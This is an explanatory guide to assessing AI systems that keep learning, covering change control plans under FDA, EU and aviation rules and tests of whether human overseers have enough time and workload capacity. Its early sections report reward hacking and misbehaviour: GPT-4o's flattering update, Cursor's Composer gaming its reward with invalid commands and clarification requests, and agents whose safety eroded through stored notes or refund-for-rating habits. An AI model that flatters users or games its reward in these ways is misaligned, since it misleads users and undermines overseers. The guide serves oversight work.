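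In Jain's simplified version of Tab's reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the user accepts a suggestion with probability *p*, the expected reward is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), which equals *p* − 0.25. Training therefore pushes the model to show a suggestion only when it has at least a 25 per cent chance of acceptance. With a more complicated reward based on the same principle, the new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. That is probably a better product. But the simplified formula doesn't measure whether the code is correct, so a suggestion with a hidden fault scores the full 0.75 if the programmer accepts it.

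OpenAI ran into a more serious version of this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

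The company began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours.

A few of OpenAI's expert testers had earlier reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the company had no release test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI sided with the users and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was badly suited to revealing that the model sought approval, because it measured whether users approved of the model.

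OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the metrics looked good, and give more weight to testers' impressions. It also promised to announce subtle updates. Its explanation of the cause was more tentative. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, but it reported no experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. GPT-4o also did not change between updates. If people reviewing a single update could miss this fault, a system that updates several times a day needs a better way to detect it.

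*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes one such system. Cursor trains Composer, a model that writes code, on its users' reactions, and can release a new version as often as every five hours, after running it through a set of tests. According to Cursor's own figures, in a comparison with users, the share of the model's edits that remained in the code rose by 2.28 per cent and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent.

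They also report two failures. Composer carries out tasks by issuing commands, such as a command to read a file. The developers originally discarded examples with an invalid command, so the model avoided a penalty if it issued one on a task it was likely to fail. Training therefore encouraged invalid commands until the developers counted them as failures. Later, because part of the reward depended on its edits, the model began asking users to clarify their requests instead of attempting risky edits. The developers were monitoring its rate of editing, which fell steeply before they changed the reward.

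Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is harder to get away with among live users than in a simulation, and that each attempt in effect becomes a bug report. This seems right for a programming tool, whose users soon notice if it stops programming. The argument is less convincing for the GPT-4o update, which its trial users liked, and it fails for the benefits office. An applicant whom the model wrongly flags does not know that last month's version would not have flagged her. The office also trains the model on confirmed fraud, and some kinds of fraud are much easier to confirm than others. The model may come to flag mostly misstated rent and miss organised identity fraud, while the share of flags that investigators confirm rises.

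### Agents that learn from experience

Experiments on AI agents show that behaviour can deteriorate while the weights stay the same. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents carry out harmless tasks and store notes on how they had done them, then gave them harmful tasks with the notes available. On one set of harmful web tasks, an agent using GPT-4o carried out 37 per cent before it had any notes and 50 per cent afterwards. For Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the figure rose from 17 to 23 per cent. Some of the other changes were under two percentage points, but all seven models got worse on all three sets of tests, which is hard to attribute to chance.

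The researchers checked whether longer instructions alone might have caused the change. When they replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length, GPT-4o carried out 38 per cent of the harmful tasks, almost the same as at the start. The cause was apparently the content of the notes, which were mostly about how to get things done and made the agents more likely to act when they should have refused. In a version of the experiment where agents kept adding notes, none returned to its original level of safety. Notes about past refusals helped, but they also made the agents refuse harmless requests.

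The decline can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. Its behaviour was stable until, between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. From then on it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings, and its safety fell sharply. Each test had only ten questions, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but the agent's logs support this account of its cause. A coding agent in the same study refused 99.4 per cent of harmful requests before it stored strategies from earlier work, and 54.4 per cent after three rounds of doing so. Telling it to use these memories only as references raised the figure to 66.9 per cent. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) adds that bad habits which earn rewards can spread from one agent to others that imitate it.

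Newer models have since replaced the ones used in these studies. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Grok 4.3, as personal assistants that could rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or skills. The assistants first did ordinary tasks and received feedback, then took safety tests with learning switched off. One assistant changed its instructions after feedback on one task, and in a later task disclosed access information that the recipient did not need.

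The learning assistants failed some of the safety tests with every model and every kind of update, while matching assistants that could not learn remained safe. Das and colleagues had selected tests that the non-learning assistants passed, then revised them to find cases where only the learning ones failed, so the results do not show how often such failures happen in practice. The experiment does show that ordinary requests, with no attacker involved, can lead a current model to unsafe habits. The learning assistants also completed more tasks in all but one comparison, so an organisation that looks only at completed work would choose them.

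### Learning only from the cases it selects

The benefits office learns whether an application was fraudulent only if someone investigates it. Each month it gets findings on at most 500 of the 10,000 applications. The model chooses which ones to flag, so it also determines most of its own future training data. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) describes a related problem with robots that choose their own tasks. A robot may get a misleadingly high score on a fixed test if it avoids situations where it would probably fail.

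In a simplified example of this effect, two districts, North and South, have the same number of applicants and the same true fraud rate, and one check in ten finds fraud in either district. The office makes 100 checks a month. By historical accident, it starts with 60 in North and 40 in South, so in the first month it finds, on average, six cases in North and four in South.

It could then divide its checks in proportion to all past findings, or send every check to the district with more findings. The average results follow, with North's figure first.

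| Month | Checks, in proportion | Total findings | Checks, all to the leader | Total findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 / 40 | 6 / 4 | 60 / 40 | 6 / 4 |
| 2 | 60 / 40 | 12 / 8 | 100 / 0 | 16 / 4 |
| 3 | 60 / 40 | 18 / 12 | 100 / 0 | 26 / 4 |
| 12 | 60 / 40 | 72 / 48 | 100 / 0 | 116 / 4 |

If all checks go to the leader, South is never checked again. After a year, North has 97 per cent of the recorded fraud but half of the actual fraud.

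Dividing the checks in proportion never corrects the original imbalance, although it looks fairer. Let *s* be North's share of the checks and *r* the fraud rate in both districts. The probability that the next finding comes from North is *sr* / (*sr* + (1 − *s*)*r*), which equals *s*. The fraud rate cancels out, so the findings reproduce whatever split the office began with. An honest applicant in North is still one and a half times as likely to be checked as one in South.

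*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models police patrols mathematically, using an urn of red and black balls to represent the crimes found so far in two areas. Each day an officer draws a ball, visits the area of that colour and puts the ball back. If she finds a crime there, she adds another ball of the same colour. When the areas have equal crime rates, the long-run share of red balls is random. It follows a beta distribution, a probability curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends only on the starting numbers of red and black balls.

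With six red balls and four black, the long-run share of red averages 60 per cent, but by chance it can end up almost anywhere between 30 and 86 per cent. With 60 red and 40 black, the average is the same, but the range narrows to about 50 to 69 per cent. A longer history therefore makes the office's split more stable, but not more accurate.

Even a slight difference in crime rates makes the outcome more extreme. Ensign and colleagues prove that if one area has a crime rate of 10 per cent and the other 11 per cent, the second area eventually receives all the visits. Dividing visits in proportion to crime would give it about 52 per cent.

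How long this takes depends on how much past data the office uses. If it counts all its past findings, a rough calculation with the same model shows that moving from an even split to 90 per cent of checks in the second district would take tens of billions of times as many findings as the office started with. If it counts only the previous month's findings, the ratio of the second district's checks to the first's grows by a tenth each month on average, and the second district gets 90 per cent of checks after about two years. The inventory should therefore record how far back the training data go. Using only recent data helps a model keep up with drift, but it also speeds up the feedback loop.

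Ensign and colleagues also simulated the process with data from Oakland, California. They compared the two neighbourhoods with the most recorded incidents. Based on estimates of drug use, the first should have received 56.7 per cent of the police. When the simulated system learned only from crimes that officers discovered, it eventually sent all of them there. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not remove it. The simulations assumed that officers found crime at its true rate, which favours the system. PredPol, a commercial product that police in Los Angeles used, sent officers each day to the areas with the highest predicted rates, which is closer to sending every check to the leading area.

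The office can correct for this by accounting for how often it checked each district. Six findings from 60 checks and four from 40 both give a rate of 10 per cent, so the apparent difference disappears. Ensign and colleagues get the same effect by discarding more of the findings from heavily patrolled areas. In their simulations, PredPol's predictions then fluctuated around the correct shares. They warn that the correction may fail if recorded crime does not reflect true crime, for example when investigators search harder in one district than in the other.

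So the office has to keep a record of every check, including those that found nothing. It also has to check some applications in every district. If all the checks for a year have been in North, the office can't calculate a recent rate for South and will have to investigate some applications there that the model did not flag.

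## Step 2: Limit the changes before they happen

Once the assessor has listed what can change, the organisation has to decide which changes to allow. Its options, from strictest to loosest, are to lock the system, let developers retrain it offline and approve each version before release, allow automatic updates within tested limits, or let it learn without restriction while people use it.

### Four levels of freedom

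To lock its model, a benefits office tests one version, puts it into service and switches off retraining. The office needs one thorough test before release, then regular checks that the version still works, because applicants and forms keep changing. Locking suits an organisation that lacks the resources for repeated thorough testing, or whose cases change slowly. The drawback is that a locked model cannot adapt, so if a fraud ring learns which answers avoid a flag, the model will keep missing that fraud.

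*Predetermined Change Control Plans* argues that medical devices that use machine learning need more than a single validation, and that regulators should allow controlled updates. The paper overstates its case by saying that these models evolve whenever they receive new data, since the manufacturer decides whether to lock them. The better argument for updates is data drift, because a locked model cannot adapt to it.

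With offline learning, a locked version stays in service while developers train its successor, which takes over only after someone has tested and approved it. Every applicant therefore faces an approved version, and the office can return to the previous one if a new version turns out badly. But the office has to test every version and check that it has kept the old one's abilities, and new knowledge reaches the model later. Offline learning is usually the best choice for a model that retrains once a month, because a month leaves time for testing.

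In an automatic update, software trains a new version, tests it, and releases or rejects it by rules that people set beforehand. No person approves each version, so the evidence has to cover those rules as well as the model. This is easiest when the software may change only one or two numbers. For example, the office might let it move the score at which the model flags an application, within a fixed range. Testers can then try both ends of the range and several points between. They can't do the same for thousands or millions of weights, so if the software may change the weights, the office has to rely almost entirely on the automatic test to reject bad versions.

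That test also has to be more accurate if it runs more often. Suppose one update in ten makes the model worse, and the test misses one bad update in twenty. With monthly updates, the office would release a bad version about once every 17 years. With daily updates and the same test, it would release nearly two a year.

Unrestricted learning is fine for a music service but very hard to justify for a system that can do serious harm, because no version lasts long enough for anyone to measure its errors or how well overseers catch them. The only protection left is a barrier like the insulin pump's maximum dose, and the benefits office has no equivalent. A cap on the number of flags limits how many people the model can wrongly accuse, but each of them may still lose a payment.

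### The FDA's change plans

A change plan is a document, approved before release, that sets out which changes a system may undergo and how each will be tested. The FDA has the most detailed scheme and calls its version a predetermined change control plan. Since December 2022, US law has let a manufacturer make a significant change to a medical device without a new application if the change follows a plan the FDA has already authorised.

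The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what to put in a plan for a device that uses AI. The details here come from the December 2024 edition, and the August 2025 edition keeps the same three parts. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan will generally be selling an adulterated and misbranded device, which is illegal.

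The first part describes the changes. The manufacturer lists each one with its reason, how often it will happen, whether software or a person will carry it out, and whether every device gets it or only those at certain hospitals. The FDA recommends keeping the list to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. These may include retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting images from another make of scanner, and improving performance for a subgroup of the patients the device already serves, once there is enough data on them.

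The second part is the protocol, which sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate it and deliver the update. Developers must not have access to the test data while they build the model, and those data should generally come from several sites that did not supply the training data. The manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance and compares the new version with both the original device and the most recent version. The protocol also explains how the manufacturer will inform users, monitor the device afterwards and, where applicable, return to an earlier version.

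If a new version misses a pass mark, the manufacturer must record the failure and not release the change. The manufacturer may test again if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. That is reasonable if a server crashed halfway through the test, but a generous reading of "unrelated" would weaken the protocol by allowing more retests. A bad version with a 5 per cent chance of passing one test has a 14 per cent chance of passing at least one of three.

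The last part is the impact assessment. The manufacturer compares the unmodified device to a version with each change, describes the benefits and risks, including the risk of bias, and explains why the planned tests are enough. It then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect.

Some of the FDA's hypothetical examples show which changes a plan does not cover. In one, intensive care software sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms as long as the software still detects nearly as many real emergencies, and the manufacturer can release such an update without asking the FDA again. But if the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer needs a new application before advertising this, because the plan did not include a way to test predictions. In another example, the plan covers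 the change to software that recommends ventilator settings, but the manufacturer also needs a new application because it had to use a different method from the planned one to establish the right answers.

Changing the plan itself also generally requires a new submission. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes a flowchart in the final guidance for deciding when a change needs one. The FDA will consider plans in which software makes the updates automatically, but it regards them as more complex and suggests that manufacturers limit what the software may change.

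Few devices seem to use that freedom. When the FDA finalised its guidance, Healthcare Dive reported that AI devices on the market were still locked. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports over 1,250 authorised devices, most with fixed algorithms, and calls the change plan the standout feature of the FDA's scheme. That is a judgement about its design. To tell whether patients are safer, researchers would need to compare devices with and without plans.

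One published example of a plan in use is Fibresolve, a device that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, without surgery. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated device had to reach the same marks as the original for overall sensitivity (the share of sick patients a test identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). It also had to do no worse than the original in subgroups of patients, and no patient's data could appear in both training and testing. This is careful work, but one well-documented device is little evidence about the others.

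Developers increasingly use one AI model to judge another, and may let the judge choose which update to release. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA has set no threshold for how accurate such a judge must be. In a 2026 discussion paper, the agency asked how to evaluate an AI supervisor, but it did not say what evidence an update needs if an AI selected it. The article proposes an independent clinical evaluation of each such update. This seems right, because a model that has learned to produce outputs the judge rates highly will also score well when the same judge tests it.

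### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a similar arrangement. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider, usually the developer, must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system, or a change that the first assessment did not plan for and that affects whether the system meets the requirements.

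For systems that go on learning, Article 43 makes an exception. A change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and described it in the technical documentation. (The EU amended the Act in 2026, so a provider should check this wording against the current text.)

The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, and the office's model is probably one of them. If the provider planned and documented the monthly retraining, each new version can go into service without another assessment. If the office began to use the fraud score to set the amount of a payment, that would change the system's purpose, and the exception for planned changes would not apply. An office that makes a substantial modification takes on the provider's duties.

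Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Providers must also take measures against any loops that remain. The two districts in Step 1 are an example, and random checks in both would be one such measure. Article 15 doesn't specify how much bias is acceptable, so the change plan must set a limit.

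The Act is looser than the FDA's scheme in two respects. Article 43 doesn't limit how many changes a provider may determine in advance, or how broadly it may describe them. And for most uses on the high-risk list, including public benefits, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, whereas the FDA reads a manufacturer's plan before the device goes on sale. A provider could therefore describe its planned changes only as "monthly retraining on new data" and approve that description itself. An office that buys such a system should ask for the pass marks that each retrained version must meet.

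Medical devices in the EU also fall under separate rules. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* explains that an update can count as a significant change and trigger a new assessment, and that the cost often leads manufacturers to sell devices with a static model. A proposed reform would introduce change plans like the FDA's. The same article warns that such plans cover only changes a manufacturer can foresee, and that developers of innovative devices often can't foresee them. This is a real drawback, but nobody will have designed a test for a change that wasn't foreseen.

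### Aviation and functional safety

Aviation regulators have concentrated on systems that developers train and then freeze. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. Engineers can test a learned system before its first flight, but a learning system would need new safety evidence for as long as it flies.

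The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has also built its guidance around models that developers train offline and freeze before approval. EASA (2026) opened a new draft for comment until 12 August 2026. It adds reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method of Matthias's lifts, and covers "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. EASA's announcement does not mention learning in operation, and adding reinforcement learning does not by itself permit such learning, because developers can train a landing system by trial and error in a simulator and freeze it before it controls an aircraft.

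Regulators are still working out how to approve even frozen models, which is one reason for caution. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that existing software standards fall short because they were designed for software built from written requirements, whereas a machine-learning model gets its behaviour from data. For example, testers of ordinary software measure how much of the program their tests have run. In a neural network, nearly every part runs on every input, so one test can achieve full coverage while providing almost no evidence that the network works correctly.

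Learning in flight would make this much harder. If each of 100 aircraft learned from its own flights, an airline would soon have 100 different systems under one type approval, and investigators could learn little about the other 99 from a fault in one. An aircraft flying without its user would also have nobody on board to notice a bad update.

EASA's rules are still under development. Its first proposal links aviation guidance to the AI Act's high-risk requirements, according to the announcement reproduced in Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. A second proposal, for particular areas of aviation, is to follow in 2026. In a conference paper of September 2026, EASA described its approach as human-centred, risk-based and covering the whole life cycle. None of this rules out a series of frozen versions, which is also how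 the benefits office would update its model.

In factories and vehicles, functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. ISO and IEC's technical report on functional safety and AI, TR 5469, sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can cover the first class. They are not sufficient for the second, but engineers can identify extra methods that fill the gap. No such methods are known for the third. A model that rewrites itself in use without tests would be difficult to put in either of the first two classes. The report is guidance, and ISO and IEC planned a successor, TS 22440, to set requirements. Engineers usually avoid the problem by keeping the learning part out of the protective system, as in the insulin pump.

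### A change plan for the benefits office

The office chooses offline learning with approval. The first version of its system flags 140 of the 200 frauds in the test set (70 per cent) and 54 of the 1,800 honest applications (3 per cent).

| Part of the plan | What the office decides |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Retrain the same model once a month on the last 12 months of findings. Adjust the flagging score, but never flag more than 500 applications a month. |
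| Outside the plan | New kinds of input data, a different type of model, a supplier's update to the form-reading software, or any use except choosing applications to investigate. Each needs a new assessment. |
| Test set | 200 confirmed frauds and 1,800 confirmed honest applications, some of them from random checks in every district. The training team never sees them. The office replaces a quarter of the set every three months. |
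| Pass marks | At least 134 of the 200 frauds and at most 63 of the 1,800 honest applications. The team also runs the original and the last approved version on the same set and explains any loss against either. |
| Approver | The head of casework, who does not manage the training team and can refuse without giving it a second attempt that month. |
| Parallel running | For one month, the new version scores every application, but only the approved version's flags count. |
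| Return to the last approved version | The office keeps that version ready to run and returns to it within one working day if the new one falls below a pass mark or the approver suspects a serious fault. |

The pass marks allow for chance, because even an unchanged model would score differently on different samples. On a fresh sample of 200 frauds, a model that flags 60 per cent of all fraud would reach the pass mark of 134 only about one time in forty. A model that flags 64 per cent would pass about one time in five, and one as good as the original would fail about one time in six. With 800 frauds in the test set and the same 67 per cent mark, the risk of passing the 64 per cent model and the risk of failing the one as good as the original would each fall below one in twenty. The office should therefore enlarge the set as investigators confirm more cases.

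Parallel running catches problems that tests on old applications cannot. Suppose each version flags 500 applications, and 400 of these are the same. Investigators would already be checking the 100 that only the approved version flagged, and the office also sends them a random 50 of the 100 that only the new version flagged. If they find fraud in 30 of the 100 but only 3 of the 50, the new version appears to be replacing correct flags with false ones, even if it scored well on the test set.

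The team trains a version in early February on findings up to the end of January, runs it in parallel for a month, and releases it in March. The office accepts this delay of over a month so that it knows what it is releasing. A new fraud scheme may go undetected during that time, which is one more reason to keep checking some applications at random.

### How change plans fail

Small permitted changes can add up to a large one. Suppose the office compared each version only with the one before it and allowed it to flag up to four fewer of the 200 frauds. If the first version flagged 140 and each update lost four, the model would flag 92 after twelve updates, or 46 per cent instead of 70, and every update would have passed. With the fixed mark of 134, the second update would fail because it flags only 132. The FDA's comparison with the original device protects against the same gradual decline.

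Changes that are harmless on their own can also cause harm when combined, as may have happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o update. A plan that permits five different changes allows 26 combinations of two or more, and few organisations will test them all. The office permits only two changes, retraining and a new flagging score, and tests them together each month.

The office keeps replacing old test cases because the test set can become outdated. If the office introduces a new form in May, a test set from the previous year doesn't contain it, and a model that misreads the form can pass month after month. But the office can't tell which version is better by comparing one version's score of 140 on last year's cases with another's 135 on this year's, so it has to run the original version on the new cases too. It also needs the fixed pass marks, because the original model will do worse as applications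 change, and beating it will become easier.

Repeated use makes a test set less reliable, even if its cases are recent. Suppose the training team builds five candidates that each flag 64 per cent of fraud, and each has a one-in-five chance of passing. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about two in three, and the team would release it in good faith. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will stop developers from learning about the test data through repeated use. The office's simplest solution is to test one candidate a month and give the training team only the result, not the cases the candidate got wrong.

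A mistake is harder to catch when it is in both the training data and the test set. If both contain the mistaken fraud records from the May form, a model that flags those honest applicants will score better than one that doesn't. The FDA asks manufacturers whether errors in their reference answers are likely to coincide with the device's errors, and the office should ask the same. For test cases, it can have a second investigator contact the applicant and decide whether there was fraud, without seeing the first finding or the model's score. This is too expensive to do for every application but possible for a few hundred.

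Finally, returning to an earlier version doesn't undo what the newer one did. The ISO/IEC specification on controllability warns that when a system fails to reach its intended state and reverts to the original one, some side effects are irreversible. The benefits office, for example, may already have sent letters. It needs a record of which version flagged each application, so that caseworkers can review a faulty version's flags and restore any payment it helped to stop. The training team also has to mark the investigators' findings from the period when the faulty version was in use, because it selected most of the applications they checked.

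The old version must also still be able to run. If the form has changed since the office last used that version, it may misread every new application, so the team should try it on current forms before each release. If the approver rejects several new versions in a row, the approved one keeps getting older. The office can therefore let each approval expire after six months. If the approved version has not passed the current test set again by then, the office processes applications without it.

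## Step 3: Check that the overseer has the time, information and authority to act

An approved version still makes mistakes. The first version of the benefits office's model flagged 54 of the 1,800 honest applications in its test set, and the office relies on five caseworkers to clear such applicants before they lose a payment. Step 4 is an experiment that measures how many of these mistakes the caseworkers catch. In Step 3, which takes less work, the assessor checks whether the caseworkers have the time, information and authority to catch mistakes, mostly by reading job descriptions, watching people work and doing some arithmetic. If they don't, she can postpone the experiment until the office has changed the arrangement.

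### What an overseer needs

An overseer can reduce risk only if she can change what happens (causal power), knows enough to tell when she should (epistemic access), controls her own actions (self-control) and wants to do the job properly (fitting intentions). These terms come from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024).

How much causal power the overseer needs depends on the task. Someone who works beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone who oversees software that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard a ranking and report the problem to the supplier. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or an organisation that ignores the overseer's decisions by default. The assessor can test for these by asking a caseworker to clear a dummy application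 and then following it through to the payment system. If the payment stays on hold until a manager countersigns, and the manager rarely does, the caseworker has no causal power.

An overseer has epistemic access when she knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what she could do about it and what would happen if she did. Her knowledge doesn't have to be complete. The assessor can show a caseworker ten old files, some with known errors, exactly as they would appear on her screen, and ask what else she would need to tell correct flags from wrong ones. When honest applicants misread the household income question on a new form, the caseworker has to see the form to discover the misunderstanding, because a score and the words "income mismatch" won't reveal it. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which lists what overseers of high-risk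 systems must be able to do, covers understanding a system's output but doesn't mention its input.

An overseer lacks self-control if she cannot decide on an action and carry it out. Lack of sleep can cause this, and so can the job itself. The paper's example is a person monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where so little happens that any normal person's mind would wander. The assessor should therefore sit through the dullest shift on the rota, rather than the supplier's demonstration, and note how long the overseer has nothing to do.

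A racist who oversees university admissions and overrides high rankings for applicants of colour is an extreme case of an overseer without fitting intentions. More often, the organisation gives people a reason to neglect the work. A personnel manager who must correct unfair rankings, but whose job is to invite only the best-looking candidates, has conflicting duties. Sterz and colleagues also suggest that people who must file a report after every override may leave wrong outputs alone. The assessor can check how much work each choice requires of the caseworker. If confirming a flag takes one click and clearing it takes a page of explanation, she has an incentive to confirm. Asking for the same two sentences either way would remove that incentive.

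Sterz and colleagues also argue that an overseer with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk, which makes an effective overseer a responsible one with fitting intentions. This account works well for judging an arrangement in advance, but less well for assigning blame afterwards. A caseworker who arrives drunk has no self-control that afternoon, so on their definition she isn't responsible for the errors she misses. Most people would still blame her, because she was in control when she started drinking. Sterz and colleagues don't say how much of each condition is enough, and they acknowledge that some of the links they draw between working conditions and good oversight still need a lot of empirical research.

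Gaube and colleagues build on these conditions and ask more detailed questions, three about monitoring and two about intervention. The right-hand column applies them to the benefits office.

| Precondition | Question | What the assessor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Available information | Do overseers have the right information? | Whether the file contains the form, the reasons for the flag and the version of the model, on the day the flag arrives |
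| Detection | Can they detect the relevant signs? | Whether a sudden run of flags from one district stands out, or disappears in a list of 500 |
| Interpretation | Do they interpret the signs correctly? | Whether two caseworkers reach the same decision on the same file, and whether anyone tells them later who was right |
| Capability | Are they able to act? | Whether they have the access rights, skill and confidence to clear a flag, and know whose job it is when two of them see the same problem |
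| Feasibility | Is the intervention available and workable at the moment? | How long it takes, what it costs, and whether it could do harm itself |

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection problem, in which the overseer gathers evidence until she has enough to justify stepping in. The amount she needs depends partly on the consequences she expects to face for a mistake. If a manager reprimands caseworkers for clearing fraudulent applicants but never hears about the honest ones they failed to clear, the caseworkers will want very strong evidence before they clear anyone.

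An assessor could most easily miss the question about feasibility. Sterz and colleagues rightly note that an unattractive option, such as halting a whole production line, is still a real one, but an assessor shouldn't rely much on this. The head of casework may have the authority to switch the model off and still never do it if 10,000 applications would then pile up with no other way to process them (Step 5 deals with the fallback).

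### The time test

An overseer also has to be fast enough. The times for each part of her work must fit within the time to harm:

time to notice + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to act + margin < time to harm

The assessor should use times from a slow but normal week. If she uses averages, overseers may well be late in a large share of cases even though the arrangement passes the check.

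Suppose a flag puts an application on hold, and an honest applicant misses her first payment if the hold is still in place after 28 days. It can take five days for a caseworker to open the file, ten for the applicant to send proof of her income, one to decide, and three to lift the hold in time for the next payment run. Those 19 days, plus a seven-day margin for illness and lost post, come to 26, so the office passes.

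The system may not pass this check for a bad update, because people can recognise one only from many files. If managers check once a month what share of flags caseworkers reject, they notice the problem after 31 days. They then need five days to find the cause, one to decide and one to return to the previous version, which brings the total to 38. By then, some people whom the new version wrongly flagged in its first days, and whom caseworkers failed to clear, have already missed a payment. If managers check every week, they will have decisions on most of the first week's flags by day 14 and can have the old version back by day 21, which just leaves room for the margin. A week's figures are enough to reveal a large change. With 100 reviews a week, chance typically moves the share of rejected flags by no more than five percentage points, so a jump of 20 points would be hard to miss.

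A car that steers itself within its lane gives the driver far less time. Suppose the car is 0.8 metres from the centre line when the software wrongly identifies a strip of tar as a lane marking, and the car drifts towards oncoming traffic at 0.4 metres a second. The time to harm is two seconds. If an attentive driver takes 0.8 seconds to notice, 0.6 to realise that the software is at fault, 0.2 to decide and 0.7 to pull the car back, she needs 2.3 seconds. She fails the test even without a margin, and a driver looking at her phone fails it by much more.

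Training might save the driver a few tenths of a second, but lengthening the time to harm is usually more promising. If the engineers limit how hard the software can steer, so that the same mistake moves the car sideways at 0.1 metres a second, the driver has eight seconds. However, the software can then no longer follow sharp bends. Where no such change is possible, the design has to protect people automatically (also covered in Step 5) rather than rely on the driver.

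An update to a self-learning system can shorten the time to harm without anyone deciding that it should. If the software learned to steer more sharply because drivers liked it, that time would fall from eight seconds back to two. Either the steering limit must be outside the part of the software that learns, or somebody must repeat the time test for every version.

### The workload test

Overseers can be quick enough to handle any single case and still have too many cases to review. The benefits office has 500 flags a month, and each takes half an hour to review. That adds up to 250 hours of work, but the five caseworkers have only 200 hours between them. They can review 400 flags, and the other 100 will wait.

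Those 100 flags also worsen the result of the time test, even though the model and the caseworkers' speed have not changed. After one month, a new flag joins a queue of 100, which takes the caseworkers about a week to clear. This raises the total from 19 days to about 26 and a half, leaving almost no margin. After two months, the queue is 200 flags long and the total is 34 days, so an honest applicant in a slow case misses her payment even if her caseworker does everything right.

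The office has two sound options. It can raise the flagging score until the model flags only 400 applications. Some fraud will then go unflagged, and the office must also lower the change plan's limit of 500. Or it can find 50 more hours a month, either by getting ten more from each caseworker or by adding a sixth colleague and a little overtime. Even then there is no slack, because if one of the five is ill for a month, the remaining four can review only 320 flags.

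Leaving both figures unchanged and letting each review shrink to 24 minutes would also bring the total to 200 hours, but nobody has shown that caseworkers can read the form and check the applicant's answers in that time. The half-hour was presumably how long this took. An assessor can spot shortened reviews by comparing the official length of a review with the times in the computer's log.

Sterz and colleagues also mention the possibility of using software to select the outputs people need to look at. In hiring, for instance, a tool could set aside assessments that are obviously fair. This can save many hours, but any error in the selection goes unseen, so overseers should also review a random sample of what it set aside.

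### How other industries rely on people

Engineers had to decide how far to rely on human operators long before anyone worried about self-learning systems. Nuclear regulators faced the question because some accidents develop quickly. *Item B-17*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains that plants in 1978 relied on operators to respond to certain disturbances. In some reactors, staff had to switch the emergency cooling to a different mode by hand after a pipe broke, and the size of the break determined how long they had to do it.

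Under the American Nuclear Society (ANS) standard *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), a plant's safety analysis could count on an operator's action only if the action met set time requirements. Otherwise, the designers had to provide automatic protection or redesign the system. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions* describes the time requirements as simple rules for early design work, with deliberately conservative margins. In Germany and several other European countries, the usual convention in safety analysis is to assume that operators do nothing useful in the first 30 minutes of an accident.

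These figures rest more on judgement than on measurement. According to an early NRC account, the society's working group lacked adequate data on how operators respond but thought designers needed guidelines anyway. In 1995 the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safeguards advised against relying on a later edition to settle the matter, because its technical basis was not available for review. ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) includes methods for calculating, validating and tracking the times for manual actions, which is closer to what an assessor of an AI system should do.

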